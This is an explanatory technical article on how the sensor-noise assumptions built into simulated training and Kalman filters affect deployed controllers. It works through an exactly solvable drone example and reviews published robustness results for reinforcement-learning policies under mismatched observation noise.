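# Sensor noise assumed in training and its effect on deployed controllers

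## What does a controller assume about its sensors?

A controller is a device or program that keeps a physical system near a desired condition by measuring it and acting on the measurement. Controllers range from simple thermostats to more complex drone autopilots. Engineers have traditionally used equations of motion to derive the rule that turns measurements into actions. In reinforcement learning, a program instead learns this rule, called a policy, by trying actions, receiving a numerical reward for the outcome, and adjusting the policy to increase its reward. Doing this on a physical machine is slow and can damage it, so developers often train policies in a simulator, which calculates both the machine's motion and its sensor readings.

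A noise model describes the size, distribution and pattern over time of a sensor's errors. Every controller has one built in, even if nobody wrote it down. We say a controller "assumes" a noise model because training or design fixes numbers inside the controller that suit one kind of sensor error better than another.

### One control cycle

Take a drone that has to hover two metres above the floor. Its computer repeats the same cycle many times a second.

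1. The drone is at some true height x. This is the true state (a full description would add speed and tilt), and the controller never has direct access to it.
2. A sensor, for instance a range finder pointing at the floor, outputs a reading y.
3. In many designs a filter combines the reading with earlier ones into an estimate of the height. Other designs leave this step out.
4. The policy turns its input, whether the raw reading or the estimate, into an action: a thrust command.
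5. The actuators, here motors and propellers, carry out the action.
6. Thrust, gravity and gusts of air move the drone to its next true state, and the cycle starts again.

The sensor's error enters at step 2 and affects the drone's motion by step 6. If a reading is 5 cm too high, the policy reduces thrust and the drone sinks, so its next true height is lower than it would have been with an exact reading.

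The simplest way to write the measurement is

y = x + v

where v is the error. The more general way is an observation model, p(y | x), which gives the probability of each possible reading when the true state is x. If v has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and variance R, the variance being the average squared error, then p(y | x) is a bell curve centred on x with standard deviation √R. The general form also covers a sensor whose errors grow with distance, or one that cannot output values above some maximum.

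### Why a reading is not a state

Textbook reinforcement learning starts from a Markov decision process, in which the policy receives the state itself and the state contains everything that bears on what happens next. A policy that receives y in place of x faces a partially observable problem. Suppose the range finder has a standard deviation of 4 cm and outputs 210 cm. The drone may be at 206 cm or at 214 cm, or, less probably, exactly on its target of 200 cm, and the right thrust is different in each case. Bayes' rule says how likely each height is:

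p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of each height before the reading arrived. Earlier readings narrow this distribution, so a policy with memory can do better than one that reacts only to the latest reading. The other factor, p(y | x), is the observation model. To act well on noisy readings, a policy has to weigh them according to some p(y | x), and training in a simulator tunes the policy to that simulator's p(y | x).

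What follows from this is easiest to see in a result by Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*. They treat noise as a mechanism that alters what the policy receives and leaves the physics alone. A policy π that acts on noisy readings then earns exactly what a different, "merged" policy π′ would earn with access to the true state. In the notation used here:

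π′(a | x) = Σ p(y | x) π(a | y), summed over all readings y

When the drone is at height x, the probability π′(a | x) that it takes action a is the policy's response π(a | y) averaged over the readings y that height x can produce, weighted by their probabilities p(y | x). Even if developers freeze π after training, a new sensor changes p(y | x) and therefore π′, so the drone in effect flies under a policy that nobody evaluated.

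### The Kalman filter in one dimension

The filter in step 3 is often a Kalman filter, which R. E. Kalman published in 1960. *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 1995) describes it as a loop of prediction and correction. To estimate the drone's height alone, the filter needs two variances from the designer: Q, for the random disturbances that move the drone between readings, and R, for the measurement noise. The standard derivation assumes that the disturbances and the noise are Gaussian with mean zero, independent of each other, and white, meaning that the error at one moment carries no information about the error at the next.

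Each cycle has three steps.

- Predict. The filter shifts its last estimate by the expected effect of the last action. Disturbances make the prediction less certain than the estimate was, so the variance of its error grows by Q. Call the new variance P.
- Compare. The filter subtracts the predicted height from the reading. The difference is the innovation.
- Correct. The filter adds a fraction K of the innovation to the prediction. The result is the new estimate.

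The fraction K, the gain, lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the filter ignores the reading and at 1 it adopts the reading outright. The best value follows from a short calculation. After the correction, the remaining error consists of (1 − K) times the prediction error and K times the measurement error. The two are independent, so the variance of the remaining error is

(1 − K)²P + K²R

and this is smallest at

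K = P / (P + R)

With that gain the remaining variance comes to (1 − K)P.

The denominator, P + R, is the variance the innovation should have, because the innovation is the prediction error plus the measurement error. Lecture notes from Clemson University compute this variance first and then obtain the gain from it. The filter therefore produces both an estimate and a measure of how far the next reading should typically fall from the prediction.

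Suppose the predicted height is 200 cm, with P = 9 cm² (a standard deviation of 3 cm) and R = 16 cm² (a standard deviation of 4 cm). The innovation should then have a variance of 9 + 16 = 25 cm², or a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the gain is 9/25 = 0.36. A reading of 210 cm gives an innovation of 10 cm, which is two standard deviations, and moves the estimate to 203.6 cm. The variance of the new estimate is 0.64 × 9 = 5.76 cm². If Q is 3.24 cm², the next prediction again has P = 9 cm², and the gain stays at 0.36 from then on.

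The calculation of P and K does not use the readings. Welch and Bishop point out that with constant Q and R, both quantities settle quickly, so engineers can compute them in advance. It also means that the filter in this form cannot detect a wrong R. If the range finder's real variance were 64 cm² and the designer had entered 16, the gain would still be 0.36, however widely the readings scattered. The innovations would scatter more widely than the predicted 5 cm, but nothing in the loop compares their actual spread with the prediction.

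### Where the noise assumption enters

Developers set the noise model in up to three places: in the simulator, in the filter, and in the margin of a safety filter.

In the simulator, the noise model is whatever the training code adds to the simulation's exact readings, and often it adds nothing. MuJoCo, a physics simulator popular in robotics research, once had an option to add noise to sensor values. Its developers removed it because users could not seed the random numbers, and so could not reproduce a run, and because they knew of no one who used it. They wrote that adding noise "should be the user's responsibility". MuJoCo still has a field for each sensor's noise standard deviation, but it only stores the number, so a model file can list a plausible noise level for every sensor while the policy trains on perfect readings. Older code also defaulted to zero noise. In Debian's *MjBaseSensor.cs*,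 a source file for attaching MuJoCo sensors, the standard deviation is 0 unless the user changes it.

Training a controller without sensor noise makes the strongest possible assumption about its sensors, that R = 0 and every reading equals the true state. Some robustness research has made the same assumption. Sun and colleagues note that two earlier methods for making policies withstand noisy observations at test time relied on clean observations during training, which a machine with real sensors cannot supply.

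Other simulators offer more detailed noise settings, though users still have to choose the values. Gazebo's *sdf::SDF_VERSION_NAMESPACE::Noise Class Reference* lists settings for Gaussian noise, a randomly drawn bias, and slow variation in that bias with its own correlation time.

In a Kalman filter, the sensor noise model is R, the measurement noise covariance, which the designer enters. Welch and Bishop describe the usual procedure, which is to take sample measurements before operation and compute their variance. Q, the covariance of the disturbances to the system, is harder to find because nobody can observe those disturbances directly. *Introduction to the Kalman Filter and Tuning its Statistics for Near Optimal* (Mohan, Naik et al., 2015) reports that in practice users generally adjust Q and R by hand until the output looks acceptable, and warns that a filter with badly chosen values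 can do worse than simpler methods of data analysis. A hand-tuned R may not equal the sensor's variance, because it may be compensating for a poor model of the motion.

A safety filter overrides the policy when the estimated state comes too close to a limit. Its margin reflects an assumption about sensor noise. If the drone must stay 50 cm below the ceiling and the filter intervenes at 60 cm, the extra 10 cm allows for error in the estimate.

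For the same range finder, the simulator's noise may come from a default, the filter's R from an afternoon of bench tests and the safety margin from a data sheet. Nothing ensures that these values agree.

### What real sensor errors consist of

A single variance gives little detail about a physical sensor's errors. Several examples below concern gyroscopes, which measure the rate of turn. *An introduction to inertial navigation* (Woodman, 2007) describes gyroscope errors in detail.

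- White noise is a fresh, independent error in every reading. In a gyroscope etched into a silicon chip, thermal and mechanical fluctuations much faster than the sampling rate have this effect.
- Bias is an error that stays constant. A gyroscope lying still on a table outputs a small rate of turn.
- Drift is a bias that wanders. The same gyroscope's offset moves as its electronics flicker and as the chip warms up.
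- Correlation in time means that each error resembles the ones just before it. A gust across the pressure port of a barometric altimeter shifts the indicated height for as long as the gust lasts.
- Dependence on the state means that the error varies with what the machine is doing or where it is. Welch and Bishop's optical tracker measured nearby beacons with less noise than distant ones.
- Outliers are rare errors far larger than the rest. Between tall buildings a satellite receiver can pick up a reflected signal and misplace a vehicle by tens of metres.
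- Saturation occurs when the true value leaves the sensor's range. A gyroscope with a limit of 250 degrees per second still outputs 250 when the drone spins at 400.
- Delay makes a correct reading out of date. If a camera system needs 50 milliseconds per image and the drone moves at 2 metres per second, the reported position is 10 cm behind.
- Dropout is the absence of any reading. Jamming can silence a satellite receiver, and the vehicle must then coast on its inertial sensors, a case that Inside GNSS's *Inertial Error Propagation* describes.

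These components affect orientation estimates differently. A computer tracks orientation by adding up gyroscope readings over time. Woodman shows that a constant bias then produces an angle error that grows in proportion to time, while white noise produces an error of random sign whose standard deviation grows only with the square root of time. For one chip-based Honeywell gyroscope, the standard deviation of the white noise error is 0.2 degrees after one hour and 0.28 degrees after two. A constant bias of 0.2 degrees per hour would produce errors of 0.2 and 0.4 degrees over the same periods.

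These errors also differ in how easily an engineer can remove them. A gyroscope's bias is easy to subtract once the engineer has measured it by averaging the output of the motionless device for long enough. Correcting for temperature is harder, because the bias of chip-based gyroscopes often depends on it in a strongly nonlinear way. Manufacturers specify bias stability under fixed conditions, usually at constant temperature, so the published figure excludes the change in bias as a drone warms up. Scale and alignment errors appear only while the device is turning, so a bench test at rest misses them.

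The plain Kalman filter describes only the white noise on this list. Simulators can reproduce some of the others. Gazebo has bias settings, MuJoCo's sensors can now have arbitrary delays and update less often than the simulation does, and the older MuJoCo file in Debian has an optional cap on a sensor's output, which imitates saturation. Even the general form p(y | x) does not fully describe drift or delay, because a reading with either one depends on more than the present height. The usual remedy is to add the current bias or the recent past to x, but the filter or policy must then infer one more hidden quantity.

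### Mismatch

A mismatch is any difference between the noise model used in training or design and the errors of the real sensor. The model understates the noise if it includes less error than the sensor has, and overstates it if it includes more. Training on exact readings understates the noise of every real sensor.

Welch and Bishop demonstrate both in a small simulation. They generated 50 measurements of a constant voltage with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 volts, so the correct R was 0.01, and ran the filter on them with three settings of R. With R at 1, a hundred times too large, the estimate was smooth but moved slowly towards the true voltage. With R at 0.0001, a hundred times too small, the estimate followed the noise from one measurement to the next. Because R is a variance, this last setting is right for a voltmeter with a noise standard deviation of 0.01 volts, a tenth of the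 true figure.

Some mismatches can't be described as simply too much or too little assumed noise. A constant measurement noise covariance R for Welch and Bishop's beacons would overstate the noise of the near ones and understate that of the far ones. A noise model can also have the right variance but treat the error as white, or uncorrelated over time, when it persists for seconds.

A sensor mismatch differs from a change in the system's dynamics. Hanging a camera under a drone changes the dynamics, because the same thrust from the same height now leads to a different next height, but the range finder works as well as before. Swapping the range finder for a cheaper one leaves the dynamics unchanged but changes the spread of readings at a given height. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) calls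 this second kind of change an observation-mechanism shift. The two can look alike in flight. A drone that bobs up and down may have a noisier sensor or may be flying in rougher air. Both increase the spread of the innovations, because a noisier sensor raises the real value of R and rougher air raises the real value of Q.

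## What does a wrong noise variance do in a case that can be solved exactly?

If height is a drone's only state, pencil and paper are enough to work out what a wrong R costs. Let x be the drone's distance above or below its target height, in centimetres, and suppose that thrust shifts the drone directly, so that speed plays no part:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

y(t) = x(t) + v(t)

The action u is the shift the controller commands, w is the effect of gusts, with variance Q = 1, and v is the sensor's error, with variance R. Both w and v are zero-mean Gaussian white noise, independent of each other. The controller is designed only to keep the variance of x small, with no penalty on large actions.

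### The best controller

With exact knowledge of x, the best action would be u = −x, which cancels the whole deviation and leaves only the next gust. With noisy readings, the best action cancels the estimate of x instead. The Kalman filter's prediction for the next cycle is then exactly zero, so the innovation is the reading itself. The new estimate is K times that reading, and the best controller is

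u = −K y

This rule needs no memory, because the controller has already acted on everything the earlier readings revealed.

In the steady state, the variance P of the filter's prediction error satisfies P = (1 − K)P + Q, so KP = Q. With Q = 1, the gain K is 1/P. Substituting this into K = P/(P + R) gives R = P(P − 1). Because the prediction is always zero, x is itself the prediction error, so P is also the variance predicted for x in training. An assumed R of 2 gives K = 0.5 and a predicted variance of 2, and an assumed R of 20 gives K = 0.2 and a predicted variance of 5.

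Now freeze K and change the sensor. Substituting the controller into the first equation gives

x(t+1) = (1 − K) x(t) − K v(t) + w(t)

The three terms are independent, so their variances add. Once the variance of x has settled at a value V, it must satisfy V = (1 − K)²V + K²R + Q, which rearranges to

V = (K²R + Q) / (K(2 − K))

Here R is the real noise variance, regardless of the value assumed in training. The formula holds for gains between 0 and 2; outside that range the deviations never settle. With K = 1/n and Q = 1, the formula simplifies to V = (R + n²)/(2n − 1), which gives the values below.

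| R assumed in training | Gain K | Variance of x predicted by training | Variance of x if the real R is 2 | Variance of x if the real R is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 0.33 | 3 | 2.2 | 5.8 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.4 | 6.3 |

### Understated noise

Suppose developers train the controller for R = 2 and deploy it with a sensor whose real R is 20. The standard deviation of the sensor's error is then 4.5 cm, where training assumed 1.4 cm. The variance of x is

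V = (0.25 × 20 + 1) / (0.5 × 1.5) = 6 / 0.75 = 8

The value predicted in training was 2, and a controller with the right gain would have achieved 5. Half of the rise from 2 to 8 is therefore unavoidable with the worse sensor, and the other half comes from the wrong gain. Sensor noise accounts for 6.7 of the 8 and gusts for 1.3, so most of the drone's movement is a response to errors in its readings.

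The motors also work harder. The action is −K(x + v), so its variance is K²(V + R) = 0.25 × 28 = 7. With the right gain it would be 0.04 × 25 = 1. In this example, any controller whose gain is right for its sensor noise has an action variance of exactly 1, equal to Q, so developers would have seen 1 in training as well.

The effect on safety is much larger. Suppose the drone must stay within 6 cm of its target. In training, the standard deviation of x was 1.41 cm, so the limit was 4.2 standard deviations away. The chance of being beyond it at a given step was about 0.002%, or once in 45,000 cycles. In deployment, the standard deviation is 2.83 cm, so the limit is 2.1 standard deviations away and the chance is about 3.4%, or once in 30 cycles. The right gain would have reduced it to 0.7%. A fourfold error in the variance made violations 1,500 times as frequent as in training because the tails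 of a Gaussian distribution fall off steeply.

Training on exact readings is even worse, because the gain is then 1 and the controller transfers every sensor error in full to the drone's height. With a real R of 20, the variance of x is 21 and the drone is beyond the limit in about 19% of cycles.

### Overstated noise

Now reverse the two sensors, so that the controller has trained for R = 20 and the real R is 2. The variance of x is

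V = (0.04 × 2 + 1) / (0.2 × 1.8) = 1.08 / 0.36 = 3

With a gain of 0.2, the position variance is 3, compared with 2 at the best gain of 0.5. Gusts account for 2.8 of the 3 because the controller corrects them slowly. If the drone is pushed 10 cm off target, a gain of 0.5 halves the average deviation each cycle and brings it under 1 cm in four cycles. A gain of 0.2 removes only a fifth of the deviation each cycle, so it takes eleven cycles. The action variance is 0.04 × 5 = 0.2, a fifth of the best controller's.

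The drone has about a 0.05% chance of being beyond the 6 cm limit. This is lower than the 0.7% predicted in training, so the drone is safer than its developers expected. But it is about 24 times as likely to be beyond the limit as it would be with the right gain.

In these two cases the wrong gain raises the variance by similar amounts, 60% when training understated the noise and 50% when it overstated it. The two errors differ in how far developers can rely on the training results. Understated noise makes the results too optimistic, and developers may not notice the problem until the system violates a limit. Overstated noise makes the results too pessimistic, so the safety figures still hold, but developers have no obvious reason to look for the lost performance. Overstating the noise can also be worse than ignoring it. With a real R of 2, assuming 90 gives a variance of 5.4, compared with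 3 when training includes no noise.

### Why a learning algorithm finds the same gains

Nothing in these results depends on an engineer having designed a Kalman filter. Suppose a reinforcement learning algorithm may only choose rules of the form u = −K y and receives a reward of −x² each cycle. Its average reward in the long run is −V, with the simulator's noise variance as R. V grows without limit as K approaches 0 or 2, and in between its slope is zero only where

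K²R + QK − Q = 0

This equation has one positive solution, which is K = 1/n when Q = 1 and R = n(n − 1). V has no other low point where gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts K to reduce V, could get stuck.

Similar results exist for filters in general. *Duality-Based Stochastic Policy Optimization for Estimation with Unknown Noise Covariances* (Talebi, Taghvaei and Mesbahi, 2022) proves that gradient descent converges to the optimal steady-state Kalman gain, and gives a version that learns the gain from data without knowing Q or R. *Policy Optimization of Finite-Horizon Kalman Filter with Unknown Noise Covariance* (Li and Ni, 2023) does the same for a filter that runs for a fixed number of steps, assuming that the equations of motion are known. These algorithms don't need a noise variance from the designer, but they fit the gain to the noise in their data, so if the data come from a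 simulator with R = 2, they will learn the gain for that value.

Noise in training therefore acts as a penalty on gain. If x has variance V now, its average square in the next cycle will be

(1 − K)²V + K²R + Q

With exact readings, the middle term is zero and K = 1 is best. Sensor noise makes that term a penalty equal to R times the squared gain.

Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, derived a general form of this result for neural networks that learn to reproduce target outputs. He added noise of variance η² to the inputs and expanded the network's output in powers of the noise. For small noise, the average error equals the error without noise plus η² times a penalty. The penalty includes second derivatives of the output, but Bishop showed that these cancel, to the same order in η², at the function that minimises the total, leaving only the average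 squared slope of the output with respect to the input. Penalising this slope is a form of Tikhonov regularisation, a standard technique for discouraging functions that vary too sharply. Reed, Marks and Oh (1992), in *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training with Noisy Input Data*, had described the same effect as smoothing. A network trained on noisy inputs learns a version of the target function blurred by the noise distribution, and it needs many more training examples to average out the noise.

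For the drone, the target output is the ideal action −x and the learned function is −K y, whose squared slope is K². Because this function is a straight line, the higher-order terms are zero and the result is exact for noise of any size. The match holds for only a single cycle, because Bishop's inputs come from a fixed distribution, whereas a controller's gain also affects which heights the drone visits next. That feedback produces the denominator K(2 − K) in the formula for V.

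### Classical analyses of wrong covariances

Control engineers studied this problem within a few years of Kalman's paper. Heffes (1966), in *The effect of erroneous models on the Kalman filter response*, derived a recursive equation for the actual error covariance (variance extended to several quantities at once) of a filter designed with the wrong value for the initial uncertainty, Q, or R. For the drone, the equation reduces to the one used above, V(t+1) = (1 − K)²V(t) + K²R + Q, where K is computed from the assumed values and R and Q are the real ones.

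Nishimura (1970), in the NASA Jet Propulsion Laboratory report *Modeling Errors in Kalman Filters*, compared the error covariance that a filter computes with its actual error covariance and with that of an optimal filter. He proved that the actual covariance is never smaller than the optimal one. The computed covariance is an upper bound on the actual one if the designer sets the initial uncertainty, Q and R all at or above their true values, and a lower bound if all are set at or below them. The example follows this pattern. Overstating R gives 2 (optimal), 3 (actual) and 5 (computed), while understating it gives 2 (computed), 5 (optimal) and 8 (actual). Lyu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Analysis of Distributed Filtering under Mismatched Noise Covariances*, found the same two orderings for a wrong R in networks of sensors that exchange their measurements enough times at each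 step.

Nishimura also simulated a filter tracking a spacecraft for ten minutes as it cruised at constant speed. The position error overshot badly when the filter's initial speed variance was either ten times too large or half the true value. He called optimistic values "especially dangerous" because they can prevent the filter from having a proper gain early on, when correction is most needed. This can be the reverse of the drone's problem, since understating R makes the gain too high, while understating the initial uncertainty or Q makes it too low.

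Raising Q raises the gain and raising R lowers it, so only their ratio affects the estimates once the filter has settled. Tronarp, Karvonen and Särkkä (2019), in *Student's t-Filters for Noise Scale Estimation*, proved that if all the assumed covariances, including the initial one, are wrong by the same factor, the state estimates are still optimal, although the filter's computed uncertainty is wrong. A designer who overstates only Q to be cautious can therefore make control worse. Suppose the real values are Q = 1 and R = 20, and the designer enters Q = 10 and R = 20. The ratio is the same as for Q = 1 and R = 2, so the gain is again 0.5 and the variance of x is 8, when the correct values would give 5. The filter computes a variance of 20. This is a valid upper bound, as Nishimura's theorem guarantees, but the controller still overreacts to its sensor.

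Engineers sometimes have a reason to choose the wrong Q. According to *Bias-Variance Trade-off in Kalman Filter-Based Disturbance Observers* (2024), a larger assumed Q lets a filter track a constant disturbance sooner but increases its steady-state error. The paper also shows that any error in Q makes the true error covariance larger than it would be with the correct Q, and that the error covariance the filter computes no longer measures its accuracy.

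A wrong covariance usually leads to a larger but bounded error. *Analysis of discrete-time Kalman filtering under incorrect noise covariances* (Sangsuk-Iam and Bullock, 1990) showed that under certain stability conditions the error covariance settles at a constant value even if the gain is not optimal. The exception it identified is that errors in the noise covariances can make the filter diverge when the system has a component that grows by itself and that the random disturbances never reach. The drone has no such component, but its filter can fail in a related way if the designer sets Q = 0. The filter's model then contains no gusts, so its computed variance shrinks with every reading and its gain shrinks towards zero. The real gusts continue, so the variance of x grows without limit.

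### Costs, dimensions, instability and nonlinearity

Real controllers usually have to limit their effort as well as their error. If the goal is to minimise the average of x² + 2u², the best action is −0.5 times the estimate of x, whatever the sensor noise, because the noise affects only the filter that produces the estimate. The controller now needs memory because it cancels only half of the estimate, so the next prediction isn't zero. If developers train it for R = 2 and deploy it at R = 20, the average is 9, compared with an attainable 6 and the 3 predicted in training. Most of the excess over 6 comes from larger actions. The variance of x is 5.7, only slightly above the 5.3 of the correctly tuned controller, but the action variance is 1.7 instead of 0.33. A developer who monitored only the drone's height could miss the mismatch.

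With several dimensions, the gain becomes a matrix, and a wrong R for one sensor can distort the estimates of quantities that the sensor does not measure. For example, a drone with a height sensor has to infer its speed from successive readings, so noise in those readings adds noise to the speed estimate. Learning is also harder, because gradient methods are not guaranteed to find the best fixed rule that acts only on the current measurements. *Policy Gradient Methods for Designing Dynamic Output Feedback Controllers* (2022) addresses this by giving the policy a finite history of past measurements and actions. A fixed gain on that history can reproduce any controller with memory whose action does not depend directly on the newest reading, and gradient descent then converges to the best one if the gradients are exact. *Policy Gradient Method for LQG Control via Input-Output-History Representation*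 (2025) extends the equivalence to systems with both random disturbances and measurement noise, but proves convergence only to points where the gradient is nearly zero. In such systems, a learned controller may differ from the Kalman solution even when the training noise is right.

In an unstable system, deviations grow unless the controller corrects them. Suppose the drone's deviation grows by 20% each cycle, so that x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) + w(t), and the best rule is u = −1.2K y. Training at R = 2 now predicts a variance of 2.6. If the real R is 20, the real variance is 14.1, and the best attainable is 11.5. The wrong gain raises the variance by a smaller proportion than before, but the predicted variance is further from the real one. Overstating R can't make this system unstable on its own, because the calculated K never falls below 0.31, however large the assumed R, and the system is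 stable for any K between 0.17 and 1.83. An engineer who lowers the gain by hand to calm the motors could take K below 0.17 and make the system unstable.

The exact formulas no longer hold when the system is nonlinear. Suppose the motors can move the drone by at most 3 cm per cycle. The controller trained for R = 2 commands a larger move than that whenever a reading is beyond 6 cm, which happened in 0.3% of training cycles. With the noisier sensor it happens in 26% of cycles, and the formula for V no longer holds. If the policy is a neural network, its response to those readings is also uncertain. Bishop's penalty weights the slope at each input by how often that input occurs in training, so training does little to determine how steeply the network responds to rare readings. A linear rule has the same slope at every reading, but a network may respond to rare readings in a way that can't be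 predicted from its training results.

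## How do trained policies behave when deployment noise differs from training noise?

In the worked example, training adjusted one number, the gain K, and a formula gave the outcome for any sensor. A neural network has thousands of adjustable numbers and no such formula, so researchers have to measure how it behaves with a different sensor. In the most complete design, they train a policy at each of several noise levels, freeze the policies, and test each one at every level, which gives a grid of results. Training only on exact readings and adding noise in the test takes less work but fills only one row of the grid.

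### Policies trained on exact readings

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticised the common practice of training policies in largely deterministic simulators and judging them only by their training scores. They found that existing methods transferred poorly from a deterministic simulation to a noisy one, and that choosing an algorithm by its training score led to the wrong choice when conditions changed.

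Wibowo and colleagues tabulate more recent results from Robust-Gymnasium, a 2025 benchmark, for a policy that makes a simulated two-legged robot run. The policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Trained and tested without noise, it scored 5,751. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 on its observations cut the score to 901, a loss of 84%, and noise of 0.15 cut it to 616. The same two amounts of noise on its actions reduced the score by only 34% and 47%, though noise with the same standard deviation may not disturb observations and actions equally.

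*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) measured how noise affects a safety constraint in simulated cars trained on 5,000 traffic scenarios from a public dataset released by Waymo, a self-driving car company. One algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), maximises reward while trying to keep the expected penalty for collisions and departures from the road below a set limit. Each event adds a penalty of 2. With exact readings, the CPO policy's average penalty was about 2 per scenario, equivalent to one event. A relatively small amount of Gaussian noise on its lidar readings, which measure distances to nearby objects, raised the average to over 10. The algorithm enforces its limit only for the readings that occur in training.

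A second CPO policy received an additional input, a prediction of how many steps remained before the next collision or departure from the road. Its cost stayed below 3 at every noise level tested. Tests on exact readings showed little of this advantage. The two policies' costs were 2.0 and 1.5, and the one with the prediction reached its destination less often, in 82% of scenarios compared with 88%.

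The prediction comes from the same readings as the rest of the input, so it adds no new information about the surroundings. Keswani and Bhattacharyya suggest that it steadies the policy's actions. In a check on 100 observations, it reduced the variance of the actions by 80 percentage points when the noise was 10% of the sensor's range, but by 3.5 points when the noise was 1%. They tested 500 scenarios per noise level and used only Gaussian noise, which does not reproduce the effects of rain or fog on a lidar. They also did not vary the training noise, so their results don't show whether training on noisy readings would have protected the first policy equally well.

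A policy that is still learning may recover from a sensor change, while a frozen one cannot. Wibowo and colleagues trained three algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid from a view of the surrounding cells. After 250 episodes they shifted that view by one cell along both axes, a constant error rather than random noise, and let learning continue for another 150 episodes. Over five runs, the success of DQN and A2C fell sharply and then partly recovered, while PPO's fell less and returned close to the course it followed without the shift.

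Results for a small sensor change may not carry over to a larger one. Wibowo and colleagues report success rates from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for policies that act on camera images. Two methods succeeded in 73% and 71% of attempts at a set of manipulation tasks after a mild change of camera view, but in only 51% and 16% after a larger change.

### Three drone policies on a grid of noise levels

*Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning based Obstacle Avoidance for UAVs under Measurement Uncertainty* (Joshi, Kapur and Kandath, 2023) varied both the training noise and the test noise. A simulated drone flies at a fixed height towards a target, past up to three randomly placed obstacles. At each step, the policy receives the distances to the target and to the nearest obstacle or wall, each along two axes. The simulator adds a new Gaussian error to both coordinates of the drone's position before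 calculating these distances, so the target and the obstacle appear shifted by the same amount. An attempt succeeds if the drone comes within 10 cm of the target without hitting an obstacle or running out of time.

Three policies were trained with PPO for 5 million steps each, with noise standard deviations of 0, 0.1 and 1.0 m. Each policy was then tested at 31 noise levels from 0 to 3 m, for 1,000 episodes per level. The tests were repeated with a filter between the noisy position and the policy, either a Kalman filter or a low-pass filter, which smooths readings by suppressing rapid changes. The approximate success rates were as follows.

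| Training noise | Exact readings | 3 m noise, no filter | 3 m noise, low-pass filter | 3 m noise, Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | near 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.1 m | 72% | 56% | 70% | 70% |
| 1.0 m | near 0 | 30% | 50% | low |

The noise-free policy's success rate fell quickly as noise increased and was near zero at 2 m. The low-noise policy did best at 0.5 m, five times its training noise, where it succeeded in 76% of episodes. This is only about two standard errors above its 72% on exact readings and is the best of 31 settings, so the rise may be due to chance. The high-noise policy almost always failed when the noise was absent or very small. Its success rate jumped to 50% at 0.3 m and then declined slowly.

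A drone can find a 10 cm target even though its position readings are typically wrong by metres, because the errors are independent from one step to the next and partly cancel. Averaging 900 such readings of a stationary drone would reduce a 3 m error to 10 cm. The policy's output also has a fixed maximum, so no single reading can send the drone far off course. A policy benefits from this averaging when it responds weakly to each reading, because strong responses make the drone follow the errors in individual readings.

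The low-noise policy's results under noise are as expected if training noise acts as a penalty on gain. The results on exact readings are more surprising. In the linear example, a controller trained for noise did slightly worse on a perfect sensor than one trained without noise, but here the policy trained with more noise did better, by 72% to 60%. Joshi and colleagues think the noise made the policy explore more during training. The difference could also be luck, because they describe only one policy per noise level. With 1,000 episodes the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, but this covers only the variation between obstacle courses. Two policies trained at the same noise level from different random starting weights might also differ by 12 points. Luck is a less plausible explanation for the gap at 3 m, where one policy succeeded more than half the time and the other almost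 never.

Unlike in the linear example, matching the training noise to the real noise did not give the best result. At a test noise of 1 m, the policy trained at 1 m succeeded less than half the time, while the policy trained at 0.1 m succeeded in more than 56% of episodes. The low-noise policy also did better than the high-noise policy at every other level tested. The linear result assumes that training finds the best gain, but training a neural network may not find the best policy. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the large errors made it hard for the high-noise policy to find patterns in its observations. That policy also had the lowest training reward of the three.

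Second, a linear controller trained for too much noise is slow but still reaches its target, whereas the high-noise policy failed when there was no noise. The filter results support the view that this policy had come to depend on random errors in its input. With the low-pass filter, its success rate followed a similar curve but started rising only at a higher noise level, as one would expect if the filter removed some of the noise the policy needed. With the Kalman filter, it did poorly throughout the tested range. Joshi and colleagues don't examine how the dependence arises. One possibility is that the policy's commands are too coarse to bring the drone within 10 cm of the target, so that with exact readings it settles beside the target or circles it, and random errors eventually push it in. Whatever the cause, adding a good filter to a policy trained on raw noisy readings creates a new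 mismatch, because the policy then receives less noise than in training.

### A constant error, and added noise that helped

Joshi and colleagues also tested the same policies with a constant error, or bias, of up to 0.3 m in both coordinates. The noise-free policy's success rate reached zero at a bias of about 0.16 m. The low-noise policy's success rate held steady up to 0.11 m and then dropped abruptly. The high-noise policy failed at nearly every bias, as it had with exact readings. Neither filter helped any of the three policies, because smoothing the readings does not remove a constant error.

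Adding random noise to the biased readings raised success rates. At a bias of 0.12 m, noise of 0.1 m raised the low-noise policy's success rate from 35% to over 70%. At a bias that was probably 0.2 m, noise of 1.2 m raised the noise-free policy's success rate from zero to over 40%. The paper gives this bias as 2.0 m, which is outside the range it tested.

They then flew two of the policies on a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter. A motion-capture system measured its position precisely, and a computer added errors to the measurements before passing them on. The motors and air were real, but the sensor noise was still synthetic. They made five flights in each setting.

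| Bias | Added noise | Successes, noise-free policy | Successes, low-noise policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 m | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.15 m | 0 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.15 m | 0.8 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.15 m | 1.3 m | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

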